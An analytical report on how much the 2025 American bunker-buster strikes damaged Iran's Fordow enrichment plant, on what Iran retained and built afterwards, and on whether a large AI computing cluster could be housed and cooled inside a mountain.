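The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", and Leavitt blamed the leak on a "low-level loser in the intelligence community". The FBI opened an investigation, Trump's lawyer threatened to sue The New York Times, and the administration said it would share less intelligence with Congress. It had already postponed classified briefings for both chambers. On 22 August it fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, though it isn't clear that the report was the reason.

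After this, American officials had an obvious incentive to report heavy damage, so their later statements are harder to weigh. Jewish Insider (2025) noted that the administration and Israel both had an interest in presenting the mission as a success. The people who described the report to journalists may also have had their own motives.

Disputes like this are common even when the targets are much easier to see. During the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders argued with the CIA about how much of Iraq's armour their aircraft had destroyed.

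### Later American assessments

By July, American officials seemed more confident that the strikes had destroyed Fordow than Natanz or Isfahan. The Daily Herald's *Iran bomb damage intel suggests two nuclear sites not 'obliterated'* reported an assessment that the strikes had destroyed only one of the three sites. A congressional aide who knew about the briefings said the attempt to collapse the buried plant at Fordow "seems to have succeeded".

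The aide was confident partly because the planners had known Fordow well, which is more a reason to trust the plan than evidence that it worked. The aide did not know whether the centrifuges at the deepest levels had broken, or whether Iran had removed them before the attack. If it had, the aide said, "then they are back in business". So even the most favourable of these accounts was mainly about the halls and did not establish what had happened to the centrifuges.

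Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell gave the estimate of one to two years on 2 July. He also said there was "no doubt" that the strikes had obliterated all three sites. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who had seen an earlier version of the plan, told CNN that planners had always expected "a temporary setback".

On 10 July defence officials said the final damage assessment would not be ready "for some time", because the intelligence agencies were still gathering information, but they had "concluded that we were successful in achieving the objective" (The Washington Times, 2025). The agencies were still working on the assessment in August, and the US government does not appear to have published a final version since. In February 2026, shortly before the United States went to war with Iran again, Trump said that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iran could have been rebuilding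 elsewhere, so his claim does not settle what happened inside Fordow.

### Israeli and Iranian accounts

Israel was more confident in public than in private. Its atomic energy commission said the strike had "destroyed the site's critical infrastructure and rendered the enrichment facility inoperable". That could be true even if every centrifuge survived, because a plant without power, air or a way in is inoperable.

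CNN reported that Israeli intelligence had found less damage at Fordow than it expected. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, Israeli officials described "major damage" there but were unsure whether the underground areas had fully collapsed. Trump hinted that Israeli agents had visited Fordow after the strike. If they did, they probably did not see the halls, because the tunnel entrances were packed with earth.

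Iranian officials contradicted one another. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 25 June that the nuclear sites were "badly damaged", and the White House quoted him to support its own case. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed the next day that the damage was serious. But Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that the strikes had achieved nothing significant and that Trump had exaggerated.

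Iran had a reason to overstate the damage, because its enemies were less likely to bomb a plant again if they thought it was already in ruins. So Araghchi's account isn't necessarily more trustworthy just because he was admitting to a loss.

### What outsiders can tell about a sealed hall

Satellite images provide good evidence that Fordow is not running. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, describes activity on the mountain in the five months after the strikes. In late July 2025 Iran built roads to the bomb holes and briefly put up a crane beside one of them, probably to inspect the damage. By 2 November it had filled the holes with soil and removed the machinery. The tunnel entrances were still blocked, and the authors thought nobody had gone in through them.

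A centrifuge plant can't run for long with its ventilation shafts full of soil and no way for staff to get in. The images don't show why Iran left the plant sealed. It may have thought the halls were beyond repair or wanted to protect whatever had survived.

Other sensors can add a little evidence. Seismometers record when the bombs exploded and help analysts estimate how much energy went into the rock, but they can't show whether a centrifuge rotor broke. Radiation detectors might pick up leaking uranium. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had reported no increase in radiation outside any of the three sites. This reveals little about the centrifuges, because a sealed hall could hold the gas from thousands of broken machines.

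Spies and intercepted messages can reveal what Iranian officials believe, and those officials presumably know what they removed before the attack. But if nobody had entered the halls, they could only guess at the damage inside. Just Security adds that Iranian officers might mislead their own leaders, and that Iran might plant false information. These are reasons for caution about Ratcliffe's source. Only three days after the strike, it is hard to see how anyone could have looked inside, unless satellites had missed a way in.

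Computer models can estimate the blast and shaking in the hall, but the estimates depend on where each bomb exploded, how the shafts bend and how strong the doors are. Albright and Faragasso concluded from the old plans that blasts from the two aim points would have travelled down two halls at right angles to each other, making heavy damage more likely. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the bombs, or most of their blast, got inside.

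Several later documents that report heavy damage also mostly repeat one early judgement rather than confirming it separately. On 23 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that he expected "very significant damage" at Fordow. The agency's September report repeated that phrase and cited his June statement. In the same report, the IAEA said it had not known the plant's operating condition since its last visit on 10 June. In November Albright and colleagues cited the September report to support their view that the damage was probably significant.

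### Would shaking alone have ruined the centrifuges?

Grossi based his judgement largely on how easily shaking breaks centrifuges. He said it was "extremely unlikely" that any had survived at the three sites, according to CSIS. If he was right, it matters much less whether any bomb reached the halls.

A rule of thumb that quarry engineers use for blasting in average rock gives a rough check:

v = 1,140 · (d / √W)^−1.6

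Here v is the fastest speed at which the ground moves, in millimetres per second, d is the distance from the explosion in metres, and W is the weight of explosive in kilograms. If a MOP with 2,300 kg of explosive exploded in the rock 75 m above the hall, the floor directly below would move at up to about 560 mm/s, roughly ten times a common limit for protecting houses near a quarry. If the floor shook 30 times a second, it would move about 3 mm each way, with a peak acceleration of about ten times gravity. A thin rotor spinning a thousand times a second very close to its casing would probably not survive this shaking.

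The result is much less certain further along the hall. The gallery in the early Iranian drawings is 250 m long, and one group of bombs landed above its south end. At the far end, the same rule gives about 75 mm/s, with a movement of 0.4 mm and a peak acceleration of about one and a half times gravity. Some machines might survive that. The other group of bombs landed across the ridge and may have been closer to the machines at the far end.

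The rule comes from quarry blasting, and its estimates could be several times too high or too low. Bombs deep in rock shake the ground harder than quarry charges, which lose energy by throwing loose rock off an open face. But irregular rock can deflect shock waves, as Jeanloz told NPR in a report that Michigan Public republished. The rule also covers only one bomb, and the Americans dropped twelve, so any machine that survived the first explosion had to survive the others.

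Grossi's argument is strongest if the centrifuges were spinning when the bombs fell. A stopped rotor has no rotational energy to tear it apart and can survive a much harder shock. Inspectors saw the plant running on 10 June, but three days later Israel cut the power at Natanz, which gave Iran a good reason to shut Fordow down. Iran then capped Fordow's ventilation shafts, which also suggests it did not plan to keep the plant running normally. If the operators slowed the centrifuges down properly, more may have survived the shaking than Grossi assumed.

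Iran could also have removed some centrifuges, but Albright and Faragasso thought this would have been slow and complicated and might have damaged them. So most were probably still in the hall. A bomb or strong blast that got in would have wrecked them whether or not they were spinning.

Grossi went further in September 2025, saying that "almost all sensitive equipment" at Fordow had been destroyed, though his inspectors had still not been inside. A month later he said that countries tracking the programme had reached the same conclusions as his agency (The Washington Times (2025)). Their agreement could be important support, since some of those governments have spies and intercepts that the IAEA lacks, but they have not published their evidence.

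The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had "destroyed or made inoperative" all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. This is much easier to defend than a claim that all were destroyed, because "inoperative" includes centrifuges that need only power and a clear tunnel, which Iran could one day use again.

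### How long was the delay?

The estimates differ partly because people were timing different things. When Grossi said "a matter of months", he meant the time Iran would need to start enriching uranium again. Ratcliffe and Gabbard meant the time needed to rebuild the damaged sites, and the Israeli commission meant the setback to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons.

American and Israeli analysts had also disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb before the war, so even if they agreed completely about the damage, they could disagree about how long it would delay Iran. According to CSIS, American intelligence thought Iran needed one to two weeks to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, and at least three months to build one it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

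CSIS considered two cases, both assuming that Iran had thousands of centrifuges in storage. If Iran also kept its 60% enriched uranium and could reach it, it might install nine cascades of IR-6 centrifuges in about six weeks and make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in another 5 to 10 days, for a total of about seven weeks, even if nothing at Fordow survived.

If Iran had lost its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, it would have to start from uranium enriched to 2–5% and build 15 to 20 cascades. CSIS estimated that Iran would need six months to a year to restore its enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the cascades, and one to two months to enrich the uranium. CSIS put the total at 6 to 12 months or more, but the steps add up to roughly 9 to 17 months if Iran had to do them one after another.

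The Pentagon's estimate of a one-to-two-year delay fits much better with the case in which Iran lost the uranium. So the length of the delay may depend more on the uranium than on the damage to Fordow's centrifuges. Grossi said in September 2025 that Iran could still enrich uranium to weapons grade within weeks, according to Iran International's *Iran could have bomb-grade uranium in weeks, Grossi tells The Times*. He presumably meant only the time enrichment would take once Iran had enough working cascades.

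Israeli officials told CNN that the American and Israeli attacks together had set Iran back two years, if nobody interfered with its rebuilding. But Israel had already claimed a two-year delay before the Americans bombed Fordow, so the figure doesn't show how much delay the American strike added. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) also warned that the claim of up to two years was difficult to verify.

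Five months after the strikes, Albright and colleagues thought Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way or make centrifuges in large numbers. The DIA's estimate could still be right, because it was presumably about how quickly Iran could recover if it tried. Albright and colleagues saw only minimal progress on rebuilding, and Iran may have held back for fear of another attack. As the scholar in American University's article argued, the delay depends partly on the choices of Iran's leaders, which no damage assessment can predict.

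### What an inspection would settle

By November 2025, IAEA inspectors had returned to many Iranian sites that the attackers had not hit (IAEA (2025)). A year later, Iran had still not let them into any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the agency's board that month that its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

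American, Israeli and IAEA officials and Iran's foreign minister accept that the attacks did serious damage, and nobody has produced evidence that Fordow has enriched uranium since. They have not established whether the halls collapsed or whether any centrifuges could work again. If inspectors could dig their way in safely, they could answer both questions by checking whether the roof was still standing, counting the machines against the 16 cascades they knew of, and opening some casings to look at the rotors. The pattern of damage would probably also show whether any bombs had exploded inside.

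Nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At any site bombed in both the 2025 and 2026 wars, inspectors might find it harder to tell which attack caused the damage.

Even a complete inspection of Fordow would not show how long the strikes delayed the programme, because inspectors would still not know how many working centrifuges Iran has elsewhere. Iran stopped letting the IAEA monitor its centrifuge manufacturing in 2021, and the agency says it will never be able to restore its record of how many Iran has made.

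## What survived the strikes, and what has Iran dug since?

Most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium probably survived the strikes, and some spare centrifuges may have too. Iran has not reopened Fordow. It has kept building at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that it began in 2020. It has also started a new and probably deeper site near Behjatabad, halfway between Natanz and Isfahan, though this may well be a missile base.

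### The 60% stockpile

Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* still uses that figure because inspectors haven't been able to update it. If enriched further, the uranium would be enough for about nine weapons at the IAEA's significant quantity each, or twelve at 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium each.

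The stockpile weighs about 650 kg as hexafluoride and would fill about 130 litres in solid form, less than a bathtub. Iran has to keep it in small containers. The standard American cylinder for highly enriched uranium is about 90 cm long and holds 25 kg of hexafluoride, so the whole stockpile would need about 26 of them. Iran's own cylinders may be a different size, but one or two trucks could probably carry everything. That makes the uranium much easier to protect than a centrifuge hall, just as an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are easier to protect than the chips it runs on.

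Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters. Some of it could be elsewhere. Fordow had produced most of the new uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran had said before the American strike that it was moving uranium to protect it.

Another possible hiding place is an older tunnel complex near Natanz, which dates from 2007. In *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso point to a truck leaving the area on the morning of 18 June 2025, four days before the American strike. By August, Iran was covering the entrances with thick concrete slabs and soil. The truck is weak evidence, but the slabs suggest that Iran had something there to protect.

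Iran also buried the three tunnel entrances at Isfahan shortly before the 2026 war, according to *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026). It had already filled entrances there in June 2025. Unless the later work only added more earth, Iran must have reopened at least one entrance in between, and could have moved cylinders in or out.

As of 29 June 2026, the entrances were still buried under earth and satellite images showed no activity, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'*. Iran could remove the earth fairly easily with bulldozers, but the digging would take time and be visible from space, so other governments would probably have some warning.

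### Spare centrifuges and the missing plant

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has left. In 2026 Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into Pickaxe Mountain the previous autumn. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this from satellite images, which can't show what is inside a closed truck.

Iran may also be trying to recover equipment from bombed buildings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes a new roof over one bombed building at Isfahan and a cleared path through the ruins of the one next to it. The roof could mean that Iran is repairing the building, or that it wants to sort through the wreckage hidden from satellites.

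Iran may have another enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 it declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attacks began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Reuters reported that the agency told member states it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let inspectors visit the plant or see its plans.

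The plant is most likely in the tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was there, and in 2025 CSIS identified a tunnel just north of Isfahan as the likely site. But a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location remained unknown. Western governments found Fordow before Iran declared it, whereas inspectors can't find the plant Iran has declared at Isfahan.

The plant may not have been ready to enrich uranium, since Grossi described it as under construction days before the attacks. If it is in the same tunnels as the uranium, Iran would have the feed and the centrifuges in one place, and even a single cascade could eventually produce enough material for a weapon. But with the entrances full of earth, staff could not come and go, as at Fordow.

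### What the 2026 war hit

The United States and Israel began a second, much larger war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American B-2s attacked hardened missile sites in the first days, but with 900 kg bombs, far smaller than MOPs. The public evidence about the nuclear sites is incomplete, and sources disagree about Pickaxe Mountain.

| Site | June 2025 | 2026 war | Condition in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
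| Fordow | twelve MOPs, then Israeli strikes on the access routes | no new damage described | tunnel entrances under earth |
| Natanz | two MOPs and Israeli strikes | hit again | entrances destroyed or badly damaged |
| Isfahan tunnels | cruise missiles at the entrances | apparently no American bunker-busters | entrances under earth |
| Pickaxe Mountain | no confirmed attack | disputed | construction continuing |

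*Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a July 2026 CNN report, says that American and Israeli aircraft hit Pickaxe several times. But CSIS wrote later that summer that Pickaxe was one of the few nuclear facilities the United States had not yet struck.

The two accounts may describe different things. The Jerusalem Post's article includes a satellite photograph of a destroyed vehicle at Pickaxe on 7 March 2026, so something probably exploded there. Israel could have hit the vehicle, or CSIS may have counted only attacks on the tunnels. Neither source describes a MOP strike on the mountain, and CSIS writes of American "hesitation" to use bunker-busters there or at Isfahan.

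Iran's attempt to protect a rebuilt building at the Parchin military site seems to have gone badly. The building is at Taleghan 2, a part of the site that Iran has used to test explosives. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) report in *Imagery Update* that Iran had nearly finished enclosing it in concrete by January 2026. By that summer, Iran was covering impact holes at Parchin and concrete mixers stood nearby, according to the Jerusalem Post, which doesn't specify which building had the holes. If it was this one, the concrete failed to keep the bombs out, which is unsurprising because a building on the surface can't have anything like Fordow's cover.

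### The memorandum of June 2026

The war led to an interim agreement in the form of a 14-point memorandum. The United States published the official text on 17 June 2026 (Treene, Liptak and Salem, 2026, *US releases official agreement with Iran. Read the 14-point text*). Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, both signed the memorandum, according to RFE/RL's *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*.

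In an initial deal with the United States to end the war, Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran also had to dilute its enriched uranium "at minimum", and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

Dilution means mixing enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium, which undoes much of the work of enrichment. If Iran diluted its 60% uranium to 5%, making one kilogram of 90% uranium from it would take about 43 SWU with tails of 0.7%, compared with 2.2 SWU from the 60% material, or about twenty times as much work. Iran would have to open the tunnels to reach the uranium, and the IAEA would have to measure the diluted uranium to confirm the result.

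Iran soon said it had not agreed to let inspectors into the bombed enrichment sites. Grossi replied that the signed deal meant the inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Five months later the inspections had not happened, and the IAEA was still asking Iran to account for the uranium.

Construction at Pickaxe continued while the memorandum was supposed to be in force. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that a promise to keep the status quo should rule out building work at any nuclear site. Iran could reply that the work was part of the status quo because it had been going on since 2020. The clause as quoted doesn't settle which reading is correct.

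On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over, three weeks after signing it. On 21 July, he signalled that the United States was escalating its strikes and might soon hit Pickaxe. By late November, after months of relative quiet, there had been little progress towards a peace deal. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) quotes Trump saying "we will definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if the United States attacks again.

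### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about 2 km south of the Natanz enrichment plant. In July 2020 an explosion, possibly Israeli sabotage, damaged a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran then announced it would build a replacement underground.

CSIS considers three purposes likely for the complex: a centrifuge workshop, an enrichment plant, or a new home for the laboratories Iran lost at Isfahan, where it could convert uranium and make uranium metal. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the complex is large enough for an enrichment plant. The IAEA has asked for access and information, but Iran has reportedly never responded. In September 2025 Pezeshkian said satellite images couldn't show what the site was for and that inspectors should come and look, but his government has not let them in.

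CSIS used radar satellites to follow the building work over six years. Flat desert looks dark on radar, while walls and graded roads look bright, so changes in brightness show where people have been building. Digging was heaviest from 2020 to April 2024, and a quieter period lasted until January 2026. Activity then rose on all the roads at once, to the highest level since the project began.

The recent work seems to be mostly construction, with little new digging. By July 2026 Iran had put concrete on the roads and some of the entrances, raised and strengthened the entrances, and begun flattening or removing the piles of excavated rock. CSIS thinks workers are now probably fitting out the inside. It doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet, partly because it saw only construction vehicles and no sign of tighter security.

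Analysts disagree about whether the June 2025 strikes sped the project up. CSIS reported in October 2025 that the pace had increased. Albright and colleagues looked at the same months and found that the project was in its late stages and was neither growing nor accelerating. They noticed water flowing from one of the four entrances, which may explain why Iran was slow to finish it. In CSIS's longer radar record, the main surge came in January 2026, so any quick response to the strikes was probably small.

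### How deep is Pickaxe?

The usual depth estimate is 80 to 100 m. CSIS warns that such figures rely on the amount of rock removed, which is a poor guide to depth because a tunnel produces just as much rubble whether it runs up, down or level.

Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran’s nuclear centrifuges from bombing* describes a "5,275-foot shield" of rock over the tunnels, but also puts them only 300-plus feet (over 90 m) down. The larger figure is almost certainly the mountain's height above sea level, since it equals 1,608 m, close to the 1,590 m that Noon Post gave for the ridge when it estimated the site's depth.

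Noon Post's figures gave about 78 m of rock above the western route and 145 m above the eastern one. The greater height would add 18 m to each. The western result matches the usual estimate, so Pickaxe may be about as deep as Fordow on its western side and considerably deeper on its eastern side.

The sources also disagree about the rock. CSIS and Cook call it granite, while Scientific American describes it as andesite, a volcanic rock, with bands of limestone. Andesite is better supported, because the article quotes an Oxford geologist who has worked in the area and calls the region a volcanic arc. The article also stresses the rock's hardness, which is its resistance to scratching rather than the crushing strength that matters for a bomb.

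Young's equation predicts that the MOP would penetrate about 6 m of andesite if the mountain is solid and 10 m if it is badly fractured. This assumes a crushing strength of about 22,000 pounds per square inch (150 megapascals), a reasonable value for andesite. The depth in strong granite would be much the same, so the disagreement about the rock makes little difference to whether a bomb could reach the tunnels.

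The entrances have U-shaped bends to protect against missiles and blast. Nobody has publicly identified a ventilation shaft like the ones the Americans bombed at Fordow. The complex must have openings for air, but Iran has had a chance to redesign or hide them since June 2025.

### The new site near Behjatabad

In November 2026 analysts pointed to another mountain site, about 62 km from both Pickaxe and the Isfahan nuclear complex. Cook reports that the Institute for Science and International Security dates the first visible work to December 2025. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, dates the start to January 2026. Work continued through the war that began weeks later. By 24 November the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall.

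Lair used elevation maps to estimate that tunnels running straight into the western arm of the site's valley could be about 150 m deep, or 200 m or more if they turned towards the centre of the mountain. The eastern tunnels could be similarly deep. These depths are only possibilities, because satellite images can't show where the tunnels go. The geology may also limit Iran's choices. Workers first dug into the western face of the mountain but gave up after a few months, leaving piles of red rock unlike the grey and gold rock from the later tunnels.

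Lair's best guess is that this is a Revolutionary Guard missile base, because the location and entrances resemble those of other bases. If so, buildings for checking missiles should eventually appear outside. The institute says only that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", which is a very low standard for a site with no known link to the nuclear programme. Lair's comparison with existing bases is better evidence.

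If Iran did put centrifuges there, the extra depth would help protect them from shaking. By the quarry rule of thumb used earlier for Fordow, a MOP exploding 10 m down would move a floor 150 m below the surface at about 200 mm/s, and a floor at 200 m at about 130 mm/s. The estimated floor speed at Fordow was up to about 560 mm/s. A running centrifuge might still break, but a stopped one would have a better chance of surviving.

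### Could a new bomb catch up?

The Air Force has ordered a prototype successor to the MOP, but it is unlikely to solve the problem just by penetrating deeper. Under Young's equation, a bomb striking at the same speed needs 2.7 times as much weight per square metre of nose to go twice as deep. With the MOP's proportions of steel and explosive, such a bomb would have to be nearly 17 m long, far too long for a B-2's bomb bay.

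Extra speed, perhaps from a rocket motor, would help a bomb penetrate deeper. But even at 1,220 m/s, the highest speed the equation covers, a bomb as heavy as the MOP would go only about 20 m into medium-strength rock, if it survived the impact. Pickaxe probably has at least four times that much cover. Better guidance and fuzes could help more, because they would help bombs follow an opening.

CSIS suggests that the United States could shut Pickaxe down without a heavier bomb by collapsing its entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan in 2025, though Iran could dig the entrances out again.

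### Did the strikes teach Iran to dig deeper?

The dates only modestly support this idea. Iran chose Pickaxe in 2020 and had done most of the digging by April 2024, long before the 2025 MOP strikes on Fordow. Behjatabad came after the strikes and may be much deeper than Fordow, but if Lair is right, it has nothing to do with enrichment.

The clearer change since June 2025 is in how Iran protects the openings to its underground sites. It has put slabs over the old tunnel entrances near Natanz, strengthened the entrances at Pickaxe and buried those at Isfahan. This is a sensible response to the attack on Fordow's shafts. Even at Fordow, Iran added berms and rocks to the approach roads in May 2026, forcing vehicles through a series of sharp turns. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks they are meant to slow vehicles rather than block them. Iran may therefore be worried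 about a ground raid, which would suggest it thinks something inside is worth taking.

The strikes can also be read as evidence that an enemy can close any site it knows about. Fordow supports this reading fairly well. In July 2026, more than a year after the attack, CNN's images showed no sign of repair at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. Whatever Iran's reasons for leaving them closed, the plants were not producing enriched uranium.

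But Iran closed some of these entrances itself, and a closed tunnel can still protect uranium cylinders, which don't need staff, fresh air or much electricity. Sealing the tunnels at Isfahan may have kept Iran from using the stockpile, but it also kept inspectors and commandos away from it.

Keeping a site closed also requires being willing to attack it again. Pickaxe has been publicly known since 2020, yet Iran has kept building there through two wars, a memorandum and repeated American threats. CSIS argues that bombing Iran every few months is unsustainable and that only a verifiable agreement is likely to last. So although the strikes show that the United States can stop work at a known plant, it may not always choose to do so.

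Albright and colleagues describe two difficult options for Iran. It could gather its surviving uranium and equipment at Pickaxe, but other countries would be watching while it dug them out and moved them. Or it could slowly build new capabilities there, checking imported parts for sabotage. Both options look worse than using a small hall that nobody has found. A small hall would be enough, since two cascades at Fordow had made most of Iran's new 60% uranium.

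## Could an AI cluster be put under a mountain?

A large AI cluster would fit under a mountain, and digging the halls would cost little compared with the chips. The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. A 1 GW cluster gives off at least a thousand times as much heat as Fordow did, far more than the rock could absorb, so the site would need a river, the sea or a large area of cooling equipment outside. A government would struggle to hide a site that size, but it could perhaps hide a cluster of 100,000 chips, which needs about an eighth of the power.

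### Comparing the two loads

Fordow's electricity use can be roughly estimated from its centrifuges' output. On the eve of the strikes, the plant held 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,742 IR-6s. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) puts the output of each IR-1 at about 0.8 SWU a year and each IR-6 at 6 to 10. With every machine running, the plant could produce about 11,000 to 18,000 SWU a year, nearly all of it from the IR-6s.

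The electricity needed per SWU depends on the machine. acamedia.info's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 50 kWh for modern centrifuge plants. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* estimates that 1,000 of Pakistan's P-2 centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year, would draw about 200 kW, or 350 kWh per SWU. On these figures, Fordow's machines drew between 65 and 730 kW. The earlier estimate from floor area was 0.8 MW, so 1 MW is a reasonable upper limit.

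Even Iran's whole enrichment programme used very little electricity. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* puts the country's installed capacity at about 58,800 SWU a year, which would take 0.3 to 2.3 MW to run.

AI chips use far more power in far less space than centrifuges. One of Nvidia's standard racks, a cabinet a little over 2 m tall, holds 72 of these chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the rack's processors use over 100 kW on about half a square metre of floor. Fordow's centrifuges together probably used as much electricity as one to seven of these racks.

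A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, needs about 130 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, which scales up to 120 MW for 100,000.

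The largest sites are now much bigger than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, and xAI's Colossus 2 second, with about 946 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Individual estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4. They also exclude cooling, which raises a site's total peak demand to 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power. The calculations below assume 1 GW (1,000 MW) of heat, so they slightly understate the problem for a cluster with 1 GW of IT power.

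### Why the mountain can't absorb the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a coolant has to carry it away as fast as the chip produces it. The flow needed is

flow = P / (C · ΔT)

Here P is the heat in watts, C is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of coolant by one degree, and ΔT is how many degrees the coolant warms. For water, C is about 4.18 million joules. If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing 1 GW of heat takes 24 cubic metres of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes.

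Evaporation removes much more heat per litre, about 2.4 million joules, so it would use only 0.4 cubic metres of water a second. That is still about 13 million cubic metres a year, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for direct water use by all American data centres in 2023. Real cooling towers need somewhat more, because operators have to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

The table gives the amounts needed if each method had to remove all the heat by itself.

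| | Fordow (at most 1 MW) | 100,000 H100s (130 MW) | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10 degrees | 0.024 m³/s | 3 m³/s | 24 m³/s |
| Water evaporated | 0.0004 m³/s | 0.05 m³/s | 0.4 m³/s |
| Air warmed by 15 degrees | 55 m³/s | 7,200 m³/s | 55,000 m³/s |
| Rock warmed by 20 degrees | 2,000 m³/day | 250,000 m³/day | 2 million m³/day |

Rock stores about half as much heat as the same volume of water, and it can't carry the heat away by flowing. Each day, a 1 GW cluster would use up the heat storage of a cube of rock about 125 m on each side. After a year the cube would be nearly 900 m on each side, which is a large part of a mountain.

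The heat couldn't spread through that much rock in time anyway, because it moves only about 6 m into a typical rock wall in a year. If the walls stay 20 degrees warmer than the mountain, each square metre is absorbing about 5 watts by the end of the first year. Halls with 250,000 square metres of walls, floor and roof would then lose a little over 1 MW to the rock, about a thousandth of the heat the chips produce.

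The same calculation gives a very different result for Fordow. If the gallery in the early Iranian drawings is 8 m high, it would have about 10,000 square metres of surface, so the rock could absorb about 50 kW. That is most of the plant's heat at the lowest estimate of its power use.

An underground reservoir could temporarily replace the outside cooling. A million cubic metres of water, warmed by 20 degrees, would absorb 1 GW for about 23 hours. But the reservoir would take up about as much space as the computer halls, and the operators would have to cool the water before reusing it.

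### What openings the cluster would need

Water needs only small openings. One pipe 3.2 m across can carry 24 cubic metres a second if the water flows at 3 m a second, and a second pipe of the same size can bring the cooled water back. The site would also need spare pipes, power cables, a road tunnel and fresh air for its staff. Even so, it might need no more openings than Fordow, which had six tunnel entrances and the two ventilation shafts that the Americans bombed.

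Cooling a 1 GW AI cluster with air moving at 10 m a second would require exhaust shafts with a total area of 5,500 square metres. That is more than the whole floor of Fordow, and the intake shafts would need the same area again. Fordow's 1 MW would need only one exhaust shaft 2.6 m across.

The cooling equipment therefore has to stay outside. AI data centres usually transfer their heat to water, then cool the water with either evaporative cooling towers or air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators with fans. Epoch AI points out that both have to be open to the atmosphere. Towers need less air than chillers because damp air carries more heat, but at 1 GW they would still draw in perhaps 15,000 cubic metres a second. Putting them underground would require shafts with a total cross-section of about 1,500 square metres for incoming air and the same again for outgoing air.

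A site beside a large river or the sea could avoid most of this equipment by pumping cold water in and warm water out. A river carrying 240 cubic metres a second would warm by one degree Celsius if it absorbed the full 1 GW of heat. The warm water can harm wildlife, and American law regulates the practice, but a government determined to bury a cluster might do it anyway.

The choice of mountain depends heavily on the water nearby. Fordow's mountain would be a poor choice because the area around Qom is dry and evaporation alone would use about 36,000 cubic metres of water a day. Distance from users matters much less. By Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel 2,500 km, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

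### Existing underground data centres

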